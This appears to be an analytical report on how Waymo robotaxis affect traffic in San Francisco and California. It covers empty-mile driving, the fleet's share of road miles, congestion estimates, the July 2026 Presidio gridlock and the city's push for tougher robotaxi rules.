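Even when a Waymo ride replaces a trip in the passenger's own car, it nearly doubles the distance driven, not counting any search for parking it avoids. With 1.4 passengers per ride, a Waymo carries about 0.7 people on average over all its miles, including those driven empty. That is fewer than a car whose owner drives alone.

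The filings do not record what passengers would have done without Waymo, and Abdelhalim does not estimate this. For human ride-hailing, Erhardt and colleagues cite surveys in which 43 to 61 per cent of trips replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not have happened at all. If the same were true of Waymo and all its other passengers would have driven themselves, the average ride would add 5.7 to 6.5 miles of driving. If most of its passengers come from Uber and Lyft, the figure is much closer to one mile.

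It is unclear whether anyone has estimated the causal effect of robotaxis on city traffic speeds in the United States or China. Abdelhalim cites no such estimate and writes that there is "very little visibility" into the services and their effect on congestion. Tarduno's method would suit the question because robotaxi companies start services on known dates and sometimes suspend them. For example, Waymo stopped service in Los Angeles during unrest in June 2025, although the unrest would also have changed traffic.

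### The fleet's share of traffic

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) adds that the company reportedly aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites figures of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles. It also attributes 1.4 million monthly rides to the Bay Area alone, but that number matches the total for all of California in the state filings.

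Waymo's California fleet drove about 362,000 miles a day in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 170 miles per car. The roads that Erhardt and colleagues studied carried 5.56 million vehicle miles on an average weekday in 2016. That was about 70 per cent of all driving in San Francisco, so the city's total was about 7.9 million. Even if every Waymo in California had worked only in San Francisco, the fleet's daily mileage would have been less than 5 per cent of the 2016 total.

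A little over half of the California fleet is in the Bay Area, which gives a better estimate of about 200,000 miles a day, or 2.5 per cent of the city's driving. The true share is lower because many of those miles are in suburbs and other cities. Uber and Lyft accounted for about 7 per cent of driving on the roads in the 2016 study.

Waymo would account for about 0.1 per cent of driving in California if the state's 39 million people generated only as much driving per head as there was in San Francisco. Its actual share is probably smaller, because most Californians live in places where people drive more.

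A 2.5 per cent share can still matter on busy streets. If every Waymo mile were extra traffic, the Bureau of Public Roads formula implies that delay on each trip would rise by about 10 per cent. If Waymo's cars instead replaced Uber and Lyft cars and drove 15 per cent further for the same trips, as in the New York projection, delay would rise by little more than 1 per cent. Neither figure includes the effect of stopping at the kerb. Changes in office work, roadworks or tourism could easily hide an effect of this size in citywide speeds, so detecting it would take a careful comparison.

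### The jams of 4 July 2026

The best-known traffic problems involving Waymo have been breakdowns. On 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars got stuck in and around the Presidio, a park beside the Golden Gate Bridge, as crowds left a firework display. Some ran out of power and tow trucks had to remove them, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The bridge was closed and many people lost phone service. Phil Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told the station that cars cannot get remote help if they lose their connection. He also said Waymo has only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars at once.

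Waymo said that "extreme traffic congestion" had disrupted several of its cars, which implies that the jam came before the breakdowns. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, reports that Uber, a competitor, blamed obstructions by Waymo's cars. Barmann also points to the large number of people who drove into the city. Waymo and Uber may both be right, since heavy traffic can trap the cars, which can then delay other drivers.

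San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary about that night and an earlier disruption during a power cut in December. He cited reports that the manual overrides for public safety staff had not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Lurie asked for working overrides, more openness about plans for big events, and proof that the cars can cope with large incidents. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and would keep working with city agencies. Later in July, Lurie backed a bill in Congress on how automated vehicles behave around first responders, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*.

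People know roughly how slow the usual rush hour is and choose their routes, departure times and trips accordingly, but they cannot plan around a robotaxi that stops without warning. Better software, more remote staff or a working override could prevent much of the delay from the jams these stops cause, without changing how far anyone travels. These fixes would do little about the traffic that robotaxis add on an ordinary day.

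The two kinds of delay also make each other worse. Suppose a street can carry 1,000 cars an hour and a stalled car halves that for 30 minutes. If 700 cars an hour arrive, a queue of 100 builds up and clears 20 minutes after the street reopens. If 900 an hour arrive, the queue reaches 200 and takes two hours to clear, and the total delay is six times as large. If robotaxis make streets fuller every day, they would increase the delay from each breakdown, including breakdowns of other cars.

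If breakdowns were frequent, people would start to allow for them, which would affect the equilibrium. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about 73 times an hour. Most of these stops probably delayed other traffic very little. Hubbard found that the rate was 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. If it stays there, the number of stops will grow as fast as the fleet's mileage, including the miles it drives empty.
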